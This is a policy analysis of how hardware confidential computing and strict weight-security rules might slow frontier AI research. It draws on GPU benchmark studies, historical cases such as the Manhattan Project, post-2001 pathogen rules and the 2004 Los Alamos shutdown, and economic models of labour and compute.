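Confidential computing is the commercial technology closest to the AI chip protections proposed in the draft. An AI server has an ordinary processor (the CPU), which issues instructions, and several graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the arithmetic. When confidential computing is on, the CPU works in encrypted memory, and data traveling between it and the GPUs is encrypted. NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, also encrypts traffic between GPUs.

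The arithmetic hardly slows down. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) found that large matrix multiplications, the main work of an AI model, ran at 99.8% of normal speed on a B300 GPU. Data transfer from the CPU to the GPU slowed much more, from 55 to 11 gigabytes a second.

Protection also slows small transfers to the GPU. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that sending one instruction to a B200 took 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.45 without. They also tested a simplified model that needed about 181 instructions for each step. A protected step took 2.41 times as long as an unprotected one when the instructions were sent one at a time, but only 4% longer when the GPU replayed the whole sequence from a recording.

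Researchers benefit less from such recordings than companies that serve finished models do, because a recording works only while the sequence stays the same, and research involves changing it. Protection is therefore likely to slow work on new methods more than work on established ones, as restricted interfaces and signed code do.

### Using a finished model

With suitable software, protected hardware slows the use of a model only slightly. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, reports that protection added just under 1% to the delay when one H100 ran Qwen-32B with inputs of about 8,000 tokens. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports that eight B300s running Qwen3.5-397B, a far larger model, produced 1 to 7.5% less text per second.

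Losses can be far larger with standard software. In tests by Asad and Grunseid, a B200 running Qwen3-8B produced 34 to 39% less text because the CPU had to wait for each new token before preparing the next step. They moved the waiting to a separate part of the program and made some other fixes. After these changes, the loss in tests of a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, was typically about 1%, and 6.5% at worst.

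The slowdown also depends on the number of GPUs and the number of requests. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) ran Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s with standard software. With confidential computing on, the model produced about 48% less text when it handled one short request at a time, and 30% less with 32 long ones, since the fixed delays were spread over more work. A researcher who tries single prompts would notice the delay more than a team that runs a thousand test questions at once.

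Protected hardware slows interpretability work more than it slows ordinary use. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes tests by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, of GLM-5.1, a 744-billion-parameter model, on eight H200 GPUs. Protection made ordinary use take 6.7% longer, and the same work took 33.4% longer under protection when a tool was copying out the model's internal activity.

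Nearly all of the difference arose because the tool can't work with recorded sequences of instructions, so the CPU had to send each instruction separately. In one set of runs, this made the work take more than three times as long even without any protection. A tool that used recordings for most of the model, and sent separate instructions only for the layers under study, could save more time than encryption adds. McCann-Sayles and Verma think this is possible but leave it for future work.

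Apart from the Stanford result, these figures come from companies with a commercial interest in confidential computing. Yin and Wang work at Phala, Asad and Grunseid at Confidential.ai, and Verma and Drean at Tinfoil, which also published the account of the Pour Demain tests. These companies have reason to show that protection adds little overhead, so the high figures they report are more convincing than the low ones. Most of the figures also come from single runs, so differences of a few percentage points don't mean much.

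### Training on several chips

Training involves more traffic between chips. Each GPU works on its own share of the data or the model, and the GPUs then combine their results, often by passing pieces around a ring. With *n* GPUs, a full exchange takes 2(*n* − 1) steps, and at each step every GPU encrypts one piece and decrypts another. A round of training with *k* exchanges therefore requires 4*k*(*n* − 1) of these operations per GPU.

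Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, used this formula to explain large slowdowns. GPT-2-XL, a small language model by current standards, needs 142 exchanges per round, which comes to 1,704 operations with four GPUs. Training took 41.6 times as long as it did without protection. Sending the data in fewer, larger bundles cut this to about three times as long.

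NVIDIA hadn't released the necessary drivers, so Lee and colleagues imitated the encryption with programs they wrote for the GPUs. Blackwell chips encrypt this traffic in hardware, and on real B200s, Asad and Grunseid found that protection slowed these exchanges by only about 10%. The 41.6 figure is therefore a poor guide to current chips. The advice to send fewer, larger bundles still holds, because Verma and Drean measured an extra 10 to 15 microseconds for each small exchange on Blackwell, and these delays add up when there are many.

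The results for training and fine-tuning are easier to compare when all of them show how much longer the same work takes.

| Chips | Work | Time compared with no protection | Fall in output | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight B200s | Training a 41-billion-parameter model | 1.13 times | 12% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | The same model, with less precise numbers to save time | 1.24 times | 19% | Asad and Grunseid |
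| Eight B200s | Training a 43-billion-parameter model that uses only part of its network for each token | 1.11 times | 10% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B300s | Fine-tuning all of Llama 3.3 70B | 1.27 times | 21% | Verma and Drean |
| Eight B300s | Training an adapter for Llama 3.3 70B | 1.42 times | 30% | Verma and Drean |
| Eight H200s | Fine-tuning all of Gemma 4 31B | 1.22 times | 18% | Verma and Drean |
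| Eight H200s | Training an adapter for Gemma 4 31B | 1.48 times | 32% | Verma and Drean |
| Four GPUs, imitated encryption | Training GPT-2-XL, after tuning | 3.03 times | 67% | Lee and colleagues |

On real hardware, protection reduces output within one server by 10 to 32%. The two groups used different models and training software, which may explain why their figures differ so much.

Adapter training loses proportionally more speed than full fine-tuning because each step involves less arithmetic, while the fixed delays stay much the same. This is a drawback for a lab whose teams use adapters to share one copy of the weights, but the lab may not mind because adapters take little compute to train.

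Faster hardware can increase the percentage of speed lost to protection. Less precise numbers speed up the arithmetic but not the protected exchanges, which then take up a larger share of the time. Yin and Wang saw a similar pattern between chips. Standard software lost about 10% of its speed on an RTX Pro 6000 and about 26% on the much faster B300, though the comparison is rough because the software versions differed slightly. Unless chip makers also speed up the protected connections, each new generation could lose a larger share of its speed.

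### Beyond one server

Frontier training runs use thousands of chips, and none of these studies measured protected training on more than eight real ones. NVIDIA supports protection across up to eight B200s or B300s. Protection is likely to slow traffic between servers more than traffic inside one. Normally a network card can exchange data directly with a GPU, but Asad and Grunseid explain that protected mode blocks this. The data has to go from the GPU to its CPU, then to the other server's CPU, and then to the other GPU, so it uses the slow encrypted path twice.

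A training run that spends a tenth of its time on traffic between servers would take 40% longer if that traffic slowed to a fifth of its normal speed and none of it overlapped with other work. Under the same conditions, a run that spends a quarter of its time on such traffic would take twice as long. Yin and Wang measured a slowdown of this size in CPU-to-GPU transfers. Labs design their training to keep the share of time spent on traffic small and to overlap the traffic with computation, but a fivefold slowdown would make both harder.

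Newer hardware should help. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes Vera Rubin NVL72, which extends protection across a rack of 72 GPUs. It promises "near-native performance" but gives no figure for training. In July 2026 NVIDIA said Vera Rubin was "ramping into full production". A large training run would still need thousands of GPUs in many racks. TDISP, a new standard for connecting devices securely, would let GPUs and network cards exchange encrypted data directly instead of through the CPU. Asad and Grunseid note that their system didn't yet have the hardware and drivers for it.

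Current chips also protect less than SL5 requires. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Blackwell relies on the CPU to isolate its memory and check its code, and Nvidia doesn't claim that the chip stops physical attacks. The draft calls for the AI chip to do these jobs itself and to resist tampering. Chips that met the draft might be faster than today's protected chips because they would depend less on the CPU, or slower because they would run more checks.

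### Other costs for researchers

Even a large drop in chip output can have a modest effect on research. Suppose one research iteration takes seven hours, including a three-hour training run. If protection makes the run take 13% longer, as with the 41-billion-parameter model, the iteration grows by about 23 minutes and the researcher completes about 5% fewer iterations. If the run takes 42% longer, as with a Llama adapter, the researcher completes about 15% fewer. If the run happens overnight, the researcher may not lose any iterations. The lab still pays for the extra computing time, which delays someone else's experiment if the chips are always busy.

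Restarting a run can take longer than the run itself. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-parameter model onto a protected B300 with the usual software. At that rate, 20 restarts would take an hour and 36 minutes. A loader they wrote took 8.4 seconds, which would cut the total to under three minutes. A lab that switched on protection without adapting its software might think the delay was unavoidable.

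Protected mode also takes away some of the tools engineers use to make code faster. NVIDIA disables detailed timing of GPU programs because the measurements could reveal protected data. Engineers can time programs on unprotected chips with made-up weights, but they may miss delays that protection itself causes. Asad and Grunseid had to trace those delays by switching their GPUs into a debugging mode that slowed the system further.

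The choice of chips could be a bigger constraint than any of these overheads. According to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, Google's AI chips, called TPUs, didn't yet support confidential computing, and Anthropic trains and runs its models on TPUs as well as on chips from Amazon and NVIDIA. If a third of a lab's computing power came from chips without this protection, and the lab required protection for all work on its frontier model, that work would lose a third of its capacity, in addition to any slowdown from encryption. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, written with the security company Pattern Labs, describes an alternative in which a protected CPU stands in for missing features in the AI chip. That could let a lab keep using more of its hardware, but the draft calls for AI chips that stay secure even when an attacker controls the rest of the machine.

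## What other secret or tightly controlled research shows

AI labs have only begun to try working behind an air gap, so the lasting effect on their research is unknown. Researchers in other fields have worked under strict controls for much longer. Most of the people who built the first atomic bomb could discuss only their own part of it. American microbiologists have needed government approval to handle anthrax since the early 2000s. In 2004 a nuclear weapons laboratory suspended most of its work after two computer disks seemed to be missing. Each case has a figure for the burden of security, but the figures measure different things, and none comes from protecting anything quite like a model's weights.

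### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project is an obvious example for anyone who thinks strict secrecy and fast research can go together. General Leslie Groves, an army engineer, ran it from the autumn of 1942 until it produced the bomb in the summer of 1945, and it employed about 160,000 people at its peak. Groves relied heavily on compartmentalization. According to the Nuclear Museum, workers learned only what they needed to know and could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors. Nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission.

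Leo Szilard, the Manhattan Project physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, told a US Senate committee in December 1945 that compartmentalization had delayed the atomic bomb by 18 months. As Leviero reported in *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*, Szilard thought that scientists failed to see that factories could produce enough light uranium (the rare isotope uranium-235) to make bombs because they couldn't talk to each other.

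Szilard thought the Americans should have realized this by the autumn of 1940. British scientists, who were free to compare notes, worked it out and told the Americans in the middle of 1941. With that earlier start, Szilard said, the United States would most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe. The Associated Press, covering the same hearing, quoted him as saying a bomb would have been possible in "about the spring of 1944 according to my best guess".

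About 57 months passed between the autumn of 1940 and the first bomb test in July 1945. If Szilard's figure of an 18-month delay is right, the work could have taken 39 months, and the slowdown was 32%. That would be comparable to the worst estimates for AI labs.

But this is one participant's guess, and he had a grievance. According to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, Groves disliked Szilard immediately, drafted a letter suggesting that the government intern him as an "enemy alien", and kept him under surveillance throughout the war. Groves was not neutral either. In Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, he recalled a warning that Szilard would be trouble because Szilard had wanted scientists to run the project.

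The dates don't quite fit either. The autumn of 1940 was only about nine months before the middle of 1941, so the missed idea explains about half of the 18 months. Szilard blamed Army officers, but Groves didn't take charge until two years after the Americans supposedly missed the idea. The Army's secrecy therefore wasn't the cause, but secrecy may still have been, because the civilian committee that oversaw uranium research from June 1940 also had strict compartmentalization rules.

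Bad management explains the delay at least as well as secrecy does. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes an American programme stuck for three years in a badly run committee with few resources. When the British sent a report of their results, the head of the programme, Lyman Briggs, filed it away without showing it to the scientists. Mark Oliphant, a physicist in the British programme, eventually flew over to find out why nobody had responded. Szilard could fairly reply that withholding reports from scientists was exactly his complaint. Still, a lab can have strict security without managers who fail to pass important results on to its scientists.

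The government's expert advisory committee also had doubts, and twice in 1941 it recommended only modest further research, according to the historian Stanley Goldberg in *Big Science* (1995). A third review, limited to whether engineers could build a bomb, led to a full programme. Even if an American had seen the possibility in 1940, persuading anyone to pay for it might have taken a while.

Goldberg had a much higher opinion of General Groves than Szilard did. In *Groves and the Scientists* (1995), Goldberg portrays Groves as understanding that the scientists were crucial but only one of many critical parts of the project. Isenstein's *Who Was the Man Behind the Manhattan Project?* (1995) quotes Goldberg calling Groves "a genius at putting large organizations together", and credits Groves with dividing the work into manageable pieces and reassembling them.

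The end of the project gives this view some support. According to Goldberg, the Hiroshima bomb used all the uranium-235 that the factories had separated, and there wouldn't have been enough for another until January 1946. By the end of the project, factory output was limiting the supply of uranium bombs, so freer conversation among physicists would have made little difference.

Szilard and Goldberg could both be right, because they were mostly talking about different years. In 1940 the Americans still had to work out whether a bomb was possible, and one good conversation might have saved months. By 1943 they knew roughly what to build and had to build it. AI labs do both kinds of work at once. They spend enormous sums on data centres and training runs, but they also depend on researchers finding new methods, which is more like the bomb research of 1940.

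### Open discussion inside the fence

Groves allowed an exception at Los Alamos, the laboratory where scientists designed the bomb. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on weekly scientific colloquia, arguing that hard problems required them. According to the Nuclear Museum, this openness extended only to the laboratory's top scientists and stayed "inside the fence".

In the summer of 1944, scientists at Los Alamos discovered that their planned way of setting off a bomb wouldn't work with plutonium. The project had already committed more than $500 million to producing plutonium. Goldberg describes how the laboratory reorganized within two weeks around implosion, an alternative that had received little attention. It tested a working implosion bomb a year later.

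The colloquia probably helped Los Alamos move quickly, but the number of people there also grew tenfold, and the project had first claim on almost anything it needed. The case shows that a lab can combine a guarded perimeter with free discussion inside and still move very fast. There was no similar lab without colloquia to compare it with, so we can't tell how much slower the same people would have been under the rules that applied everywhere else.

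Szilard also blamed those security rules for keeping Americans from discussing plutonium production with their Canadian colleagues, who went on to develop a better process. He was again objecting to restrictions on conversation, not to the guards around the project's valuable physical products, uranium and plutonium.

When Groves defended the surveillance of Szilard in 1943, he wrote that "one letter or phone call once in three months would be sufficient" to pass on vital information, which is why secrets of this kind are so hard to keep. Someone could also leak a lab's algorithmic insights in a letter or phone call, but not its weights.

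The Manhattan Project's secrecy was also far from perfect. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) reports that the project generated more than 1,500 leak investigations, and Ord describes Soviet spying on it as a dramatic success. However much the compartmentalization rules slowed the work, the project still lost its secrets to the Soviet Union, the rival most interested in them, though it might have lost them sooner without the rules.

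In The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein describes scientists' early fear that secrecy would "gut the scientific process", along with their desperate fear of what would happen if the information spread. Their dislike of the rules is well documented, but it doesn't show how much time they lost.

### Anthrax and Ebola research after 2001

The rules on dangerous pathogens are a better comparison because they restrict access to an object. In 2001, anthrax spores sent through the US mail infected 22 people, five of whom died. Congress responded with two laws. The USA PATRIOT Act barred certain people, including anyone with a serious criminal record, from possessing "select agents", which are pathogens and toxins the government lists as dangerous. A second law, passed in 2002, extended registration from laboratories that sent or received select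 agents to all laboratories that held them. It also limited access to people who had a legitimate need and had passed a government check.

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, looked for the effects of these laws by comparing scientific publications from before and after 2002 on two select agents, the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. As a control they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the rules don't cover. They counted papers, authors and collaborations, and divided the number of papers by the US research funding awarded.

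The last measure showed by far the largest effect. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, gives the averages, from which the percentages below follow.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Fall | Fall relative to the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 82% | 73% |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 57% | 34% |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (control) | 26 | 17 | 35% | n/a |

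Papers on *Klebsiella*, the control, also became more expensive, although nobody had tightened the rules on it, so something else was raising the cost of microbiology. The last column is based on the assumption that the same would have happened to anthrax and Ebola research without the new laws. If so, a given sum of money bought about a third fewer Ebola papers and almost three-quarters fewer anthrax papers than it would have without those laws.

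The magazine The Scientist's headline about the study, *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, is only half right, because the number of papers per year rose after 2002. The numbers of researchers and collaborating organizations also rose, and Dias and colleagues concluded that the field had received an overall stimulus, but funding had grown faster than output. If a field's funding triples while the cost of each paper doubles, it publishes 50% more papers, but someone who looked only at the cost per paper would think research had slowed by half.

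The increase in output is encouraging for AI labs, which care more about speed than cost. But microbiologists got more money and colleagues at the same time as the new rules, and an AI lab that tightens security won't automatically get more chips or senior researchers to compensate.

It's also unclear how much of the extra cost came from the rules. Morse points out that the study didn't consider what kind of research people were doing. Experiments on animals in high-containment laboratories are expensive, and the price of the animals had risen. Universities were also making scientists charge more of their salaries to grants, though that should have affected *Klebsiella* research as well.

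Another reason for doubt is that the cost per paper rose much more for anthrax than for Ebola, even though researchers working on either faced the same laws. Perhaps the laws changed less for Ebola researchers, who already needed the most secure type of laboratory. Or perhaps funding for anthrax research grew faster after the attacks than researchers could turn it into papers, which would have little to do with security.

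Morse has a reason to look for other explanations. He worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which helps enforce the rules, and had co-chaired the committee that designed their first version in 1996. But the explanations he found are plausible, and the study can't rule them out.

### How the pathogen rules slowed people down

The researchers' accounts make it more plausible that the rules had some effect. Dias and colleagues also interviewed scientists by phone. According to Morse, most saw more collaboration after 2002 but found it significantly slower and more tedious because of limits on sending organisms and entering laboratories. Nearly all complained about paperwork.

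Morse also cites a survey from 2004 and 2005 in which about 40% of select agent researchers said they had used research funding for required security upgrades. Security spending doesn't produce papers, so this accounts for at least part of the rise in cost. A 2006 study found complaints that keeping inventories of samples was tedious. An AI lab that keeps a few central copies of its weights should have less trouble with inventories, although tracking saved checkpoints could add some of that work.

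In a later survey, 93.4% of the researchers said that the government should regulate these agents, and respondents rated the background check as the most effective part of the system. Many also worried that accidentally breaking a rule would hurt their careers. That worry could make people avoid work that the rules allow, and counting waiting hours would not measure this lost research.

Some well-known scientists announced that they would give up select agent research rather than comply with the laws. Dias and colleagues found that authors entered and left the field faster after the laws, but found no such change among *Klebsiella* researchers. Many newcomers didn't stay, though Morse suggests that some may have been graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees. The departures lend some support to Brundage's fear that strict security drives researchers away, but the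 field still grew.

The laws covered every laboratory in the United States, so an American who wanted to keep studying live anthrax couldn't avoid them by changing employers. But if only one AI lab adopts strict security, its researchers can leave for a lab with looser rules, so departures could hurt that lab more than they hurt American microbiology.

The rules also improved over time. At first, the same controls applied to every agent on the list, and critics argued that this made the less dangerous ones needlessly hard to study. A 2010 executive order required officials to identify the agents with the greatest potential for misuse. A panel chose 13, and laboratories that hold them must now meet extra requirements, such as three physical barriers and continuing assessments of staff. An AI lab could similarly reserve its strictest controls for its newest models and relax them as each model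 falls behind the frontier.

### The 2004 shutdown at Los Alamos

The Los Alamos laboratory is a second case about guarding objects, here computer disks. On July 16, 2004, its director suspended all but critical work. In the preceding weeks, a laser had partially blinded a student, and staff had reported two classified disks missing. *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (GAO, 2005), a report by the US government's auditors, describes the suspension's length and cost.

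Only the riskiest work was suspended for seven months, though the press described the whole suspension as lasting that long. Managers sorted the laboratory's work into 384 activities and let each resume once it had passed a review. Nearly all of the 341 low-risk activities, such as administration and unclassified computing, had resumed by the middle of August, nearly all of the 25 moderately risky ones by November, and nearly all of the 18 riskiest by February 2005. If every activity counts equally and each resumed on the date given for its risk level, the average halt was about a month and a half.

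This average understates the harm, because much of the weapons research depended on work with nuclear materials and classified disks, which was among the 18 riskiest activities. But some critical experiments continued under special supervision the whole time.

Nobody knows what the suspension cost. The laboratory estimated $121 million. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the federal agency that oversees the laboratory, put the upper limit at $370 million. Its figure is higher partly because it included administrative support and counted each unit as idle until all of that unit's activities had resumed. GAO concluded that neither figure was accurate, and that it couldn't calculate a better one because the laboratory hadn't recorded how its staff spent their time.

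AI labs could easily repeat this mistake. A lab that wants to know how much its security rules slow research has to start recording waiting times before it introduces them. If it waits until researchers complain, it will have no earlier record to compare their complaints with.

The research recovered better than one would expect from the cost figures. Many programmes had to postpone milestones, but managers told GAO that almost all had caught up by the end of September 2005. The nuclear weapons programme changed only one major delivery date. It kept the others partly by leaving scientists less time to analyse test results and make changes if a test went wrong. The results matched the predictions, so the shorter schedule caused no problems. An AI lab that made up lost time by cutting its safety tests might miss a problem.

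A recovery like this is possible after a halt but much harder under a permanent slowdown. A lab that stops for six weeks and then resumes full speed stays six weeks behind, whereas one that works 10% more slowly is 3.6 months behind after three years and keeps falling further behind. The stand-down is therefore a reasonable comparison for OpenAI's freeze on experiments in 2026, when the company also reviewed suspended work case by case. It offers little evidence about what happens once the new rules are in place and everyone is back at work.

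The missing disks that led to the Los Alamos shutdown had never existed, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Government Denies $14M Costs for Los Alamos Security Shutdown* (2005). A lab tracking thousands of copies can lose months to a clerical error, but an AI lab with only three or four copies of its weights could check within minutes that none was missing.

By March 2005, Los Alamos had destroyed about 15,000 classified disks and drives and moved the remaining 20,000 into 20 central vaults staffed by a small number of specialists. Of these cases, this is probably the closest match to RAND's advice that AI labs keep fewer copies of their weights, in fewer places, with fewer people in charge of them. GAO asked about the suspension but not about how much time scientists later spent fetching disks from the vaults.

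The vaults didn't end the laboratory's problems. GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008) describes how a contract employee unlawfully removed classified information in 2006. GAO's earlier report may help explain why such incidents kept happening. It described a long-standing attitude at the laboratory that safety precautions were too cumbersome and not really necessary. Laboratory officials said that employees had ignored procedures before both 2004 incidents and then tried to cover them up. Strict rules that researchers consider pointless can take up time without adding much protection.

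### How well each case fits

The Manhattan Project mainly restricted ideas, so it is most relevant to labs that want to protect their algorithmic insights or that adopt the SL5 draft, which includes protections for research. Szilard's figure of 18 months is therefore a poor guide to how much guarding weights alone would delay research. The other two cases are closer to weight security because they restricted access to objects.

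| Case | What the rules restricted | What people measured | Compared with | Fit for guarding weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Conversation and travel | One scientist's guess of an 18-month delay | An imagined project without the rules | Poor |
| Select agents | Possession of pathogens | Papers per research dollar | The years before 2002, and an unregulated bacterium | Fair |
| Los Alamos suspension | Almost all work, for one to seven months | Estimated costs and missed milestones | Planned schedules | Poor for daily work, fair for a sudden freeze |
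| Los Alamos vaults | Access to classified disks | Nothing about speed | Nothing | Good, but without a result |

The fall of about a third in Ebola papers per dollar is the least bad of these figures for estimating the effect of weight security. It comes from a real comparison, and the anthrax figure is more likely to reflect the surge in funding after the attacks. But the Ebola figure measures cost, not speed, and the effect on an AI lab could be larger or smaller.

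An estimate based on research with dangerous pathogens could be too high for AI because microbiologists who study a live virus have to handle it, while most AI researchers can work through an interface. Pathogens are also harder to protect than model weights. A thief who takes a tiny sample can grow more, while someone who copies a tiny part of a model's weights has very little. People with some training can also isolate many select agents from nature without stealing anything.

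Evidence from microbiology could understate how much strict security would slow AI research, because AI research moves faster. An extra working day per experiment reduces a microbiologist's output by only about 5% if each experiment takes 20 days, but it can halve an AI researcher's output if each takes one day. Rules that microbiologists found merely tedious could be much more damaging in AI research, where people expect to try a new idea every day.

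## How lost working time becomes slower AI progress

AI research needs computing power as well as researchers' time. Researchers think of ideas and write the code, and chips run the experiments. So even if a lab knew exactly how much of its researchers' time security takes, it would not know how much security slows its research.

### A model with two inputs

Economists often describe this kind of production with a Cobb-Douglas function, which raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. For AI research it would be:

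rate of progress = labour^a × compute^(1 − a)

Labour is the researchers' working time and compute is the computing power available for experiments, each as a fraction of what the lab has now. Without the security burden, both equal 1, and so does the rate of progress. The number *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour matters. At *a* = 0.5, labour and compute matter equally, and the rate is the square root of their product.

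The losses in the examples below are illustrative. If strict security takes 30% of researchers' time, labour falls to 0.7 of its normal level. The square root of 0.7 is 0.84, so progress slows by 16%. If protected hardware also takes 10% of the compute, which is at the low end of measured overheads, progress falls to the square root of 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.79 of its normal rate. That is a 21% slowdown, so a year's progress takes about 15 months.

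Losing 30% of working time slows progress by only 16% because each remaining hour becomes more productive. The same chips are spread over fewer hours of work, so each hour has 43% more compute, and researchers can run larger experiments or test ideas they would otherwise have dropped. By the same arithmetic, a lab could return to its old pace by buying 43% more compute for research.

| Value of *a* | Slowdown from losing 30% of labour | Slowdown if the lab also loses 10% of compute | Time for a year's progress, with both losses |
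|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10% | 17% | 14.4 months |
| 0.5 | 16% | 21% | 15.1 months |
| 0.55 | 18% | 22% | 15.3 months |
| 0.7 | 22% | 25% | 15.9 months |

The total varies less with *a* than the loss from labour does. When labour matters less, compute matters more, so a larger loss from hardware partly offsets the smaller loss from labour.

Many researchers never use the frontier weights. If the rules apply to only half the researchers and take 30% of their time, labour falls by 15% and progress by 8% at *a* = 0.5. If a lab applies the rules to everyone, as the SL5 draft largely would, labour falls by the full 30%.

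Research is also only one source of AI progress, because labs train each new model with more compute than the last. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, attributes about two-thirds of progress to better algorithms and one-third to larger training runs. If security slows algorithmic progress by 16% and doesn't affect the growth of training runs, overall progress slows by about 11%.

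### What the evidence says about *a*

Nobody has measured *a* at a frontier lab. Redwood Research guesses 0.55, and considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible.

Spending offers another way to estimate *a*, because in this model a lab that spends its research money efficiently puts a share *a* of it into labour. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests 0.7 on this basis, since labour accounts for around 70% of research and development spending in general. But AI labs buy far more computing power than most research organizations. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an article written by an AI model, estimates from the research group Epoch AI show labs spending less on staff than on research compute, which would put *a* below 0.5.

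The best recent evidence on how research labour affects AI progress comes from AI tools, which add labour, whereas security measures reduce it. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain. Assuming that researchers used to spend half their time coding, Kwa estimates that coding agents made each researcher about 2.5 times as productive. In April, however, Anthropic had estimated that the effect on its overall progress was "well short of" a doubling. Kwa thinks the two estimates are consistent because overall progress also depends on compute.

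METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central figure as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it.

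This is decent evidence that labour matters, because help with research work would have made little difference if compute alone set the pace. It is much weaker evidence of how much labour matters. Combining Kwa's 2.5 with METR's central figures suggests that AI assistance alone would have made progress 1.7 times as fast, which implies an *a* of about 0.6. But METR wouldn't be surprised if the true acceleration were 1.3 or 3 times, and those figures imply values of *a* from about 0.2 to 1.

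Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, also disputes the 80%, pointing out that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. METR ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, but not growth in research compute. If Anthropic increased research compute in step with its researchers' productivity, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half, and the implied value of *a* falls too.

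The interviews don't settle whether labor or compute limits AI progress more. One researcher told METR they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code", according to Barlark. Ideas come from people, so this researcher named both labor and compute as limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't examine it.

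A value between 0.3 and 0.7 therefore seems reasonable, and nothing public justifies a narrower range.

### When compute can't replace researchers

The Cobb-Douglas model assumes that extra compute can always make up for lost labour, at a price. A more general formula drops that assumption:

rate of progress = (a × labour^ρ + (1 − a) × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The new number, σ, is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. At σ = 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas model. Above 1, the inputs replace each other more easily. At 0, they can't replace each other at all, and the scarcer one limits output, as with left and right shoes.

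Estimates of σ for AI research vary widely depending on how compute is measured. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, and they measured how much the labs increased compute per employee in response. This gave a σ of 2.58, meaning that compute replaces labour easily. They then measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, since those experiments need more compute as models get larger, and the estimate fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

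The data are thin: Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They lacked figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI as saying that there is no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution for AI research. For comparison, Epoch AI gives 0.7, an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing.

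Most of this disagreement doesn't matter when the loss of labour is moderate. The table assumes *a* = 0.5 and a lab whose labour and compute start in balance.

| Elasticity of substitution | Slowdown from losing 30% of labour | Slowdown from losing 75% of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu, total research compute) | 16% | 42% |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 16% | 50% |
| 0.7 (American manufacturing) | 17% | 55% |
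| 0 (no substitution) | 30% | 75% |

Only the extreme case changes the answer much for a 30% loss. In that case, the effect also depends on which input was scarcer to begin with. If researcher time was scarcer, losing 30% of it slows progress by the full 30%, and also losing 10% of the chips adds no further slowdown. If chips were scarcer and researchers had time to spare, losing 30% of their time might not slow progress at all, while losing 10% of the chips would slow it by 10%.

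The extreme case is hard to dismiss because the estimate near zero comes from counting near-frontier experiments, which are the ones weight controls affect. A researcher who has to study the newest model can't make up for lost access by running more tests on a small one. The Cobb-Douglas figures look like the better guess for the lab as a whole, but a slowdown close to the full loss of working time is quite possible for a team that works only on frontier weights.

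The same reasoning applies to the different tasks in a researcher's week. Some rules slow only coding, such as required approvals for code changes and the ban on interactive debugging in the enclave. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and these rules make it 30% slower, the researcher's output falls by 16% in a Cobb-Douglas model, and the lab's progress falls by 9%. Kwa argues that other research work can't be a strict bottleneck on coding, because that would have prevented the eightfold rise in code output.

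### Longer waits between dependent steps

So far the model represents lost time as fewer hours of work. Many security measures take up few working hours but make researchers wait, which can be better or worse than losing hours of work.

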